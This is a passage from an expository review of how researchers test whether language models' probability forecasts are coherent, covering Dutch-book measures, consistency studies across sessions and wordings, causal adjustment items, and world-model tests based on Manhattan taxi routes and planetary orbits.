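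*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) found a similarly uneven effect when it applied projection to a model's judgements of whether statements were true. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

When untrained GPT-5.1 was given the probabilities and the rules but not the reasoning behind the forecasts, its answers satisfied every rule but became 4% less accurate. When it was given the reasoning, its answers became 5.8% more accurate but remained almost as inconsistent as before. A large improvement in consistency or accuracy can therefore come with little improvement in the other, or even a loss.

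Comparing versions of the trained model confirms this. Removing the reasoning cut the gain in accuracy from 9.3% to 2.7% and hardly affected consistency. Removing the consistency penalty left many more violations but made no significant difference to accuracy. The related questions made no significant difference to accuracy either, since a model trained on ten runs of the same question did almost as well. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from learning to weigh up reasons, and very little from making related forecasts agree, though Yuan and colleagues fairly say that their system needs all these ingredients to improve both accuracy and consistency.

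### Consistency added from outside

Projection can make any set of numbers coherent. If someone picks 0.9 and 0.7 at random as the probabilities of an event and its opposite, projection returns 0.6 and 0.4, which pass the negation check.

So consistency among a forecasting system's final answers is weak evidence of how it arrived at them. The first forecasts may have come from unrelated associations that a later step reconciled. A tester studying the underlying model needs its answers from before any such step. If only the final answers are available, the tester can use relationships that the correction didn't cover. For example, Yuan and colleagues' system corrects only sums and chains, so its conditional probabilities would be more informative than its answers about opposites.

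A model can also correct itself within a single answer. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together, although it still saw only one question per conversation. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but violations of Bayes' rule didn't fall. Developers could also train a model to correct itself by penalising incoherent answers, as Andrews proposes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports that training of this kind reduced a typical measure of inconsistency between statements and their negations from 0.282 to 0.0015. Asking related questions in separate sessions would not reveal that a model had learned to do this, so a tester would also need to check restrictions that the training didn't target.

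## Searching a whole set of forecasts for a guaranteed loss

Forecasts can pass every check on two or three questions at a time and still be inconsistent as a set. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three countries a 50% chance of recession next year, and gives each pair a 0% chance of both being in recession. Each pair passes the "and" check, because two events with a 50% chance don't have to overlap. But if none of the three recessions can overlap, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 150%. The inconsistency appears only when all six forecasts are tested together.

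### De Finetti's theorem

In *La prévision* (1937), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated stated probabilities as prices. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6, they should be equally willing to buy or sell a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor can then choose which contracts to trade with the forecaster, and whether to buy or sell each one. A Dutch book is a set of these trades that makes the forecaster lose money whatever happens.

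By De Finetti's theorem, a finite set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution exactly when there is no Dutch book against it. If a distribution fits, every bet priced at the stated probabilities has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of those bets. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so none can exist. The converse makes the theorem useful for testing, because whenever no distribution fits, some combination of bets makes money in every outcome.

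In the recession example, the bettor sells the forecaster a contract on each country for 50 cents, collecting $1.50, and buys a contract on each pair for nothing. If one country has a recession, the bettor pays out $1. If two do, the bettor pays out $2 but gets $1 back from the contract on that pair. If all three do, the bettor pays out $3 and gets $3 back. The bettor never pays out more than $1 net, so the bettor keeps at least 50 cents.

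The loss is hypothetical, because nobody trades with language models at the probabilities they state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also points out that an incoherent forecaster can refuse to bet, and that reversing every bet would guarantee the forecaster a gain. A Dutch book matters here because it proves that no single distribution could have produced the forecasts.

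### Finding the most profitable bets

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the size of the best Dutch book. Their questions concern z, a share's return on the next trading day divided by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833.

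To find the best bets, they first list the atoms, which are the most detailed outcomes that the questions distinguish. The incidence matrix M has a row for each question and a column for each atom, with a 1 wherever that outcome would make the answer yes. For these three questions it is:

| Question | z between −1 and 0 | z between 0 and 1 | z anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
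| Between 0 and 1? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Between −1 and 1? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i and bᵢ for the number of $1 contracts on it that the bettor buys, with a negative number for contracts sold. If atom j occurs, the bettor's profit is

Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

A computer then finds the stakes that maximize the smallest of these profits, subject to Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1. Without this cap, the bettor could double any profit by doubling every stake. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

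The best plan here is to buy a third of a contract on each narrow range and sell a third of a contract on the wide one. The purchases cost 0.7833/3 and the sale brings in 0.8167/3, which leaves 0.0111. If z falls in either narrow range, the bettor receives a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. Otherwise, no contract pays anything. The bettor is therefore certain to make 0.0111 per unit staked.

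The largest guaranteed profit from a total stake of 1 is also the smallest amount d for which some coherent set of forecasts lies within d of every stated probability. Raising the two narrow forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes them consistent, and no smaller adjustment would. If a coherent set lies within d of the stated forecasts, the bettor's expected profit under its distribution is the sum of each stake times the difference between the coherent and stated probabilities for that question. With a total stake of 1, this sum can't exceed d, so the guaranteed profit can't either. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to show that the best bets guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such d.

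In the recession example, the bettor makes 0.5 on six contracts, or 0.083 per unit staked. The nearest coherent forecasts therefore give each country a 41.7% chance of recession and each pair an 8.3% chance.

This measure treats all gaps of the same size alike, unlike the arbitrage score used for the ten checks. Adding a question can raise this measure but never lower it, so its values for different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

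### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, and two stocks for each date. Each prompt showed a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They split the possible values of z into four ranges at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. They asked the models about each event in a separate session. Across all the experiments, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

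Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released ten days before the sample begins, so it can't have memorised the outcomes. Another reason for choosing it was that early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. Its mean score was 0.0021, so on average a coherent set of forecasts lay within about 0.2 percentage points of every answer. The score reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. Rounding doesn't explain these small inconsistencies. The model gave answers to four decimal places, so rounding could account for a score of at most 0.00005.

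At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean score of 0.199, almost 100 times as high. For comparison, a forecaster who answered 50% to all 14 questions would score 0.25, because a bettor could sell a quarter of a contract on each of the four ranges for a total of 0.50 and pay out only 0.25. Coherence varied less in *Latent Coherence*, where the worst of seven frontier models was about 4.5 times as incoherent as the best.

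The models' Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. This is partly because hardly anything predicts a stock's return on the next day, which leaves little room for skill. If returns follow a bell curve, a forecaster who gave each range its bell-curve frequency for every stock on every day would expect a Brier score of about 0.205. Squaring the errors also makes the differences look smaller. If the most accurate model's probabilities were exactly right, those of a model with a score of 0.216 would typically be off by about 14 percentage points.

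Significance tests on pairs of models are better evidence that coherence varies more than accuracy, because they account for sampling error. Of the 105 possible pairs, 101 differed significantly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. The comparison still somewhat favours finding differences in coherence, because chance market movements over the 50 trading days affect every Brier score but not the coherence scores.

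More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, much stronger than in the earlier checks on news and platform questions. The task may also explain part of this correlation, because when the best available forecasts are close to fixed frequencies, answers that scatter around them are both less coherent and less accurate. On questions that reward knowledge, a model could be consistent without being well informed, or the reverse. Some of the 15 models were also trained on data from after the sample period, which could have improved their accuracy.

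### Questions that link stocks or days

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about combinations, such as the probability that stock A is in its top range while stock B is in its bottom one. Adding all 16 combinations to the separate questions about the two stocks raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.0024. Adding questions that linked returns on different days also raised the score.

Adding questions can never lower the score, so another comparison used sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about stock A alone and four about combinations of A and B. In the linked sets, the four combinations paired one of A's ranges with each of B's ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of A's range. In the dispersed sets, each combination involved a different range of A, so its probability only had to be at or below the probability of that range. Incoherence was 0.001 higher in the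 linked sets. In a similar comparison with two days, it was 0.002 higher.

This rise doesn't show that the model had trouble connecting two stocks or two days. A forecaster who worked from a single distribution but made a small error on each question would show the same rise, because almost any error breaks an equality, while a loose inequality can still hold. It is harder to explain in this way why including the second stock's returns in the prompt made the answers about the first stock less coherent, even though the questions about the first stock were the same.

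### Remarks and instructions

Small changes to the prompt had larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, and used the same note with all 14 questions. Most of the seven notes they tested, including remarks about having had coffee and about a phone battery at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the writer claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of about 70%.

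A forecaster with a single distribution could reasonably treat someone's optimism as weak evidence that the share will rise, but would then raise the probabilities of some ranges and lower others. The gut-feeling note may instead have pulled every answer towards 0.70. For example, a model might otherwise give an event 0.30 and its opposite 0.70. If the note moves each answer a tenth of the way to 0.70, they become 0.34 and 0.70. These add up to 1.04, so a bettor can make 0.02 per unit staked.

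Giving the model relevant information didn't reliably make its answers more coherent. Naming the company made them slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made them much less so. Stating how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range improved coherence, but telling the model to count them itself and then apply its judgement made coherence much worse. When the prompt states the frequencies, every session starts from the same four numbers. A forecaster could be perfectly coherent by repeating those numbers and their sums, without knowing anything about how shares behave.

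Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging the runs brought only a modest improvement. By contrast, most of GPT-5.1's inconsistency about opposites was random.

### Asking all the questions at once

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistencies almost vanished, leaving about what rounding would produce. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found a similar effect with 30 groups of related questions about politics, technology and other subjects. When models answered the questions in separate conversations, more than half the groups usually contained a Dutch book. When they answered within one conversation, the number of groups with a Dutch book fell to three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one for Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model from Google.

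So these models can apply the rules of probability when given the related questions together. They may have a usable distribution but not draw on it when asked a single question. A model asked only whether z will fall between −1 and 1 may give a familiar figure for "most days", but work out how likely each range is when given the full list. *From Prompts to Posteriors* instead attributes the incoherence across conversations to the lack of a persistent common representation, which would mean that the model has no stored distribution and has to construct one in each conversation.

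The other possibility is that the model only makes the numbers add up. This is easy with the 14 questions, because the model can choose any four probabilities that sum to 1 and get the other ten answers by addition. Someone who assigned 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the four ranges at random would score a perfect zero. Jhang notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) that asking for related probabilities together makes the constraint between them visible in the prompt.

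Andrews and Sarkar's experiment with pairs of questions gives some support to this second explanation. Asking about an event and its opposite together made the answers more coherent, but asking about two more loosely related events made them less coherent. If any extra question led the model to consider the whole distribution, both kinds of pair should have helped. The result isn't decisive, though, because an event and its opposite may be a better reminder of the distribution.

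Accuracy could help separate the explanations, since a model that draws on real knowledge when given all the questions together should also forecast better. Jhang had models give probabilities for three options that covered every possibility, all in one answer, then rescaled them to add up to 1, and found no confirmed gain in accuracy. A tester could also repeat all 14 questions in fresh sessions, changing their order or adding an irrelevant remark. The probabilities of the four ranges should stay about the same if the model draws on a stable distribution. If it only makes the numbers add up, each set of answers could be coherent but differ from the others.

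### What a pass rules out

Andrews argues that tests like this one have an advantage over lists of separate checks. Because de Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, a score of zero means that at least one probability distribution fits all the answers. Those answers would therefore pass any other test based on the rules of probability. Any further criticism of the forecasts would have to rest on something else, such as outcomes, a theory of the economy or new questions.

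Adding questions can easily change the result. In the recession example, the forecaster passes if the tester asks about only two of the countries. Andrews and Sarkar's program also covers only unconditional probabilities, so it leaves out questions such as how likely a recession is if interest rates fall. Of the ten checks, those on conditional questions were the best guide to accuracy.

The number of atoms, or possible combinations of answers, limits how many questions a tester can add. Four ranges a day give 256 atoms over four days and more than a million over ten, and 30 unrelated yes-or-no questions give over a billion. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* notes that checking a large set for full coherence is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In practice, testers have to choose events with a simple structure or check only part of a larger set.

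Andrews also recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster of share prices, because the test assumes all the answers come from one agent. A model playing two roles might reasonably give different answers. Differences caused only by rewording a question still count as violations.

### Defining understanding by the absence of Dutch books

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* goes further and proposes defining a model's understanding of words as coherence. A model understands a set of words to a given degree if nobody can guarantee more than a small profit by betting on a few logically related statements that use them. The bets can also exploit differences between the model's answers to two versions of the same question. By this standard, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B understands "capital of", with a typical guaranteed profit of almost zero, but not "higher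 than", where the typical profit from statements about mountains was 0.43 per unit staked.

The same paper proves that a model trained perfectly to imitate text can still be incoherent. Suppose half the training text comes from bank analysts who predict no recession, and half from bloggers who predict one. Analysts write 70% of the formal text and bloggers write 70% of the informal text. A model that learns these patterns exactly will give a recession a probability of 0.3 when asked formally and 0.7 when asked informally. A bettor can buy a bet on a recession from the model at 0.3, sell it back at 0.7 and keep the difference whether or not a recession comes. More text of the same kind won't remove the gap. Each author's view is consistent, but the model is inconsistent because it mixes those views in different proportions depending on how the question is worded.

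The absence of Dutch books is too weak as a definition of understanding, though. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* acknowledges that a consistent believer in a flat earth would pass. In the paper's first experiment in training a model to avoid Dutch books, half the runs failed. Some gave 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Adding a penalty for inaccurate answers to questions with known answers prevented this in eight of ten runs. Low incoherence could also be misleading in models without this training. Qwen2.5-7B's typical incoherence score over all the statements was close to zero, but the model was almost certain of nearly every answer.

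Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about their own measure, using the example of the forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by 150%. The table compares their 15 models with three imaginary forecasters answering the 14 questions, assuming that returns follow a bell curve.

| Forecaster | Incoherence | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 models (observed range) | 0.002 to 0.199 | 0.197 to 0.216 |
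| Answers 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Is certain that z will be above 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Gives bell-curve frequencies every day | 0 | 0.205 |

The full set of questions catches the forecaster who always answers 50%. But the forecaster who expects every share to jump every day passes perfectly, despite being wrong about 8 of the 14 events on most days. Adding an accuracy test would catch that forecaster, but not the one who relies on bell-curve frequencies. This one ignores everything in the prompt, yet is perfectly coherent and about as accurate as the language models. A tester could catch this forecaster by changing the past returns in the prompt, because the answers would stay the same.

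## Tests in worlds whose rules are known

Nobody knows the right probability that a share will rise tomorrow, so a forecaster who ignores the evidence can look as good as one who uses it. In an artificial world, the researcher writes the rules and can calculate the right answer to every question. The researcher can then check separately whether a model's answers agree with each other, whether they are correct, and whether they follow from the world's rules.

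### Adding up over hidden causes

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven language models short sets of invented records and asked about events whose causes the records didn't state. One item is about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Plants like this close 30% of the time, and three sources have reported on this one. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and 65% of sources are careful. One newspaper, the Gazette, reports that the plant won't close. The records don't state whether the Gazette is careful or careless, but they suggest that it is probably careless.

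The model answers five questions in separate sessions: how likely the plant is to close, how likely the Gazette is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely closure is in each case. The answers should obey the law of total probability:

P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

This is the rule behind the expected evidence check on forecasts, but here the model has to infer the cause from the records, and the tester knows the right answers. Without the Gazette's report, the odds of closure are 0.73 to 1, a probability of 0.42. A careful paper is 0.15/0.85 = 0.18 times as likely to deny a closure that will happen as one that won't, so its denial cuts the odds to 0.13 and the probability to 0.114. For a careless paper the ratio is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, and the probability falls only to 0.374. The chance that the Gazette is careful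 is 0.258, so:

P(closes) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash compares the model's direct answer with the answer that its other four answers imply. The residual is the difference between the two in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. This scale magnifies differences near 0 and 1, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

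The table shows three imaginary models that all give the right probabilities of closure for a careful and a careless Gazette. Residuals and errors are in log-odds.

| Imaginary model | P(careful) | Implied P(closes) | Direct answer | Residual | Error in direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about everything | 0.258 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherent but wrong | 0.500 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0 | 0.32 |
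| Right about closure, but incoherent | 0.500 | 0.244 | 0.307 | 0.32 | 0 |

A tester who knows the rules can distinguish all three models. A consistency check doesn't distinguish the first from the second, and an accuracy score on the closure question doesn't distinguish the first from the third.

### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

A model's answers may fail to add up because they vary slightly each time or because its judgements conflict. To tell which, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the residual scatters around zero as the wording changes, the answers are unstable, and averaging several of them would mostly solve the problem. A residual that stays away from zero under every wording points to a persistent conflict between the model's judgements.

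Suppose one item has residuals of −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 under the three wordings, and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The variances across wordings are 0.21 and 0.01, which average 0.11, so the rewording noise is √0.11 = 0.33. The mean residuals are 0 and 0.4, and their squares average 0.08. But a mean of three noisy residuals contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts 0.11/3 = 0.037, leaving 0.043. The persistent residual is √0.043 = 0.21, and it all comes from the second item.

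The results for the seven models, in log-odds, were:

| Model | Mean size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 |
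| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 |

The average gap ranged from 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but much more of Gemini's seems to persist. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently wrong on a few. For most models, the persistent part of the residual varied in direction from item to item, so adding a fixed correction to every answer could not remove it.

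The split between noise and persistent incoherence is less precise than it appears in the table. Each wording was put to the model only once, so the "rewording noise" includes any random variation that would appear if the same wording were repeated. The three wordings are also nearly synonymous, so an inconsistency that persists across them might still disappear if the records were reordered. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they were computed as if all residuals were independent, although many items supplied two residuals that share the same direct answer.

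The models did best when the records gave every number. On the simpler items of this kind, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055. Other items replaced the numbers with words such as "usually". Six of the seven models still had average residuals of 0.11 or less when diagnosing a fault from a verbal inspection log. The worst results came from verbal items about claims with several linked parts that all had to be true, where the average residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

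A language model can do well on the fully numerical items without a stored picture of the world, because every session begins with the same numbers. The same was true of the share prices, whose past frequencies the prompt stated. The verbal items are closer to economic forecasting, which seldom comes with such complete instructions.

### When incoherence signals error

Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error in the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was below 0.1. Potash points out that part of this link is automatic, because if the direct and implied answers are 1 apart, at least one must be 0.5 or more from the truth. Difficulty also explains some of the link, since verbal items tended to produce both more incoherence and more error than fully numerical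 ones.

The residual doesn't show which answer to change. When Gemini's answers were badly incoherent, the direct one was usually less accurate, but for Haiku and DeepSeek it was usually the implied one. Across all items, the implied answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Replacing every direct answer with one calculated over the hidden causes would therefore often make it less accurate.

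Coherent answers could also be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average residual. Some of this error may reflect vocabulary more than reasoning, because the correct answer to a verbal item depends on a number that the item's generator replaced with a word. A model that takes "usually" to mean 80% when the hidden figure is 70% will be wrong even if it reasons perfectly.

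Longer reasoning didn't seem to make models more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Comparing models from different developers is weak evidence, but the amount of reasoning a model did on different wordings of the same question was also unrelated to its coherence.

### Seeing and doing

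Potash's causal items are questions about what would happen if someone intervened. In one, a laboratory has tested 500 batteries from two production lines. Technicians chose a slow or fast charging method for each battery, and a table shows how many batteries kept more than 80% of their capacity.

| | Older line | Newer line | Both lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow charging | 22 of 108 (20%) | 182 of 233 (78%) | 204 of 341 (60%) |
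| Fast charging | 20 of 113 (18%) | 31 of 46 (67%) | 51 of 159 (32%) |

Slow charging looks far better overall, but the technicians mostly used it on batteries from the newer line, which last longer anyway. To find the effect of charging every battery slowly, we need to weight the two lines by their shares of all 500 batteries, 0.442 and 0.558, instead of their shares of the slowly charged ones. This is the back-door adjustment:

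P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) × P(y | x, z)

The symbol y stands for keeping the capacity, x for the charging method and z for the production line, and do(x) means someone imposes the method. For slow charging the result is 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526, and for fast charging it is 0.454. The difference between the methods shrinks from 28 percentage points to 7.

Potash compared each model's direct answer about the intervention with the answer implied by its own probabilities for z and for y given x and z. Each model faced ten comparisons, one for each of two charging methods in five such tables. Five models were almost perfect, with average residuals of 0.002 or less. DeepSeek and GLM each made one mistake, both on the same table. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, exactly the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity, when the right answer was 0.605. GLM made the same mistake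 for fast charging, answering 0.375 instead of 0.275. In other sessions, both had correctly given the probabilities needed for the adjustment.

Five tables are too few to establish that a model is reliable, because a model that gets 40% of such tables wrong would still have an 8% chance of getting all five right. A larger problem is that the prompt supplies the causal assumptions. It states that the technicians didn't assign the methods at random, and that the model should assume the production line was the only factor affecting both the method and the result. The model then has every count it needs to apply a textbook formula. In the earlier example of credit and house prices, the two forecasters disagreed about which causes which, and the model never has to answer that kind of question in these items.

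*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) leaves more of the causal reasoning to the model. It provides a story, a table of data and tools for writing code, and the model has to work out whether the data can answer the question. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly according to how permeable their soil is, and permeability also affects erosion directly. Because permeability was not measured, no adjustment for the recorded variables can isolate the effect of irrigation. On the exam's right-or-wrong questions, some of which the data cannot answer, GPT-6 Astra scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.8 81% and GLM 5.3 73%. These questions cover more than causal effects, but the spread suggests that near-perfect scores on the battery tables are weak evidence of how well a model handles harder causal problems.

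### A map learned from taxi routes

A street map contains thousands of connected facts, whereas the items about plants and batteries involve only a few quantities. A model can therefore get nearly every local fact right and still have a map that doesn't fit together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on lists containing an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The training data didn't include the map itself, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets joining them.

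Some networks were trained on the shortest routes between two points, some on routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and some on random walks. All almost always chose a legal next turn. On new journeys, 97% of the routes produced by the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest.

A high share of legal turns is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

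They therefore proposed two tests of longer sequences. The *compression* test compares how the network continues two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same directions are legal after both routes, so the network fails if it accepts a continuation after one and rejects it after the other. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The test resembles asking a forecaster the same question in two wordings.

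The *distinction* test takes two routes that lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. The test measures what share of these continuations the network recognises. The table also shows how often the networks completed a valid route when Vafa and colleagues randomly replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
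|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Roughly shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

When detours affected just 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes average about 40 turns, so roughly a third of the test routes would have included a detour. About the same share failed, so a single detour seems to have been enough to make most routes invalid.

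Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have to pass above other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

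They found a similar gap in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every one of their puzzles about seating three people when the clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring only 0.21 for compression.

### A bad map, or a lost driver

The control with random errors assumes that a network with a good map would make scattered mistakes. But a driver who has a good map and is mistaken about where they are will choose turns that would be right at another intersection. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and concluded that it had a good map but tracked its location incorrectly.

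The researchers first found the pattern of internal activity that went with each intersection. These patterns let them identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. They could also predict, in 89% of cases, which intersection a legal move would lead to. To test whether the network used the patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with one for an intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern of a random intersection.

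The network stores more than 4,500 of these patterns in a small space, so they overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the true position weakens, and another intersection's pattern can take over. Training rides rarely reach this situation because they begin about 9 moves from their destination, whereas the journeys used to produce the impossible map typically began 32 moves away.

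A network can fail the compression test because it loses track of its position after the two routes end. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network had the right position at the end of both routes in every pair, but it failed the test on 94 pairs because it lost track of its position during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and made the continuations longer, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still almost always had the right position at the end of each route.

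Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. With detours that took the turns the network rated least likely, the success rate rose from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position therefore explains some of the network's failures, but many remained after this change.

The reply also mainly concerns one of the three kinds of network. In the other two, trained on shortest or roughly shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections to the same standard. Vafa and colleagues had trained a decoder that located the taxi correctly more than 90% of the time in both kinds, so these networks held information about position in some form. But the evidence that they lacked a usable map of the streets still stands. These networks performed almost perfectly on ordinary journeys because shortest routes rarely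 require knowledge of the streets on either side.

Better training reduces the problem. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of routes when random detours replaced 75% of its turns. A transformer trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn scored 0.71 and completed 95%. A network trained to predict several turns ahead also completed 95%, but scored only 0.64 for compression. So a network can become much better at coping with detours without treating equivalent routes more alike. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns ahead improved both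 measures on the shortest-path data.

### Orbits without gravity

The taxi experiments tested networks on the kind of task they had trained for. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues instead examined how a network adapts to a new task, on the principle that its inferences from a few examples reveal how it organises the world. Their network predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future path depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies in its system. A network that had learned this should easily learn other things that depend on the same quantities.

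Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets, each pairing moments in an orbit with the values of a different simple function of mass, position and velocity. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for new moments. If the network organised orbits as Newton did, the copies should have given similar predictions for moments when these quantities were similar. Instead, they often gave different predictions for such moments and similar predictions for moments when the quantities differed greatly.

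The force experiment was a more specific version of this test. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After training the network further on examples of the force, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five random samples gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

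The five formulas are good evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law, but they don't show that it used five different laws. All the predictions came from one trained network, and the samples came from the same collection of simulated orbits. If no simple formula in m₁, m₂ and r describes the network's predictions well, the search can return a different poor fit for each sample. The network might have been using piecemeal rules, as Vafa and colleagues concluded, or a single rule that depends on other quantities.

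Three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the numbers weren't labelled as forces in the prompt, so a model able to use Newton's law could have failed only because it didn't recognise that the law applied.

### Kepler's model instead of Newton's

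Johannes Kepler predicted the motion of the planets by fitting ellipses to their paths, decades before Newton explained those paths by a force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer can also predict planetary motion by fitting ellipses, and that details of its design determine whether it learns Kepler's approach or Newton's.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, much as a language model has a symbol for each common word. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant bins. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, these representations reflected position only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and argue that a network can't calculate a force without accurate distances. But the trained network's predictions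 were excellent, which suggests that it had more precise information about position in some less direct form.

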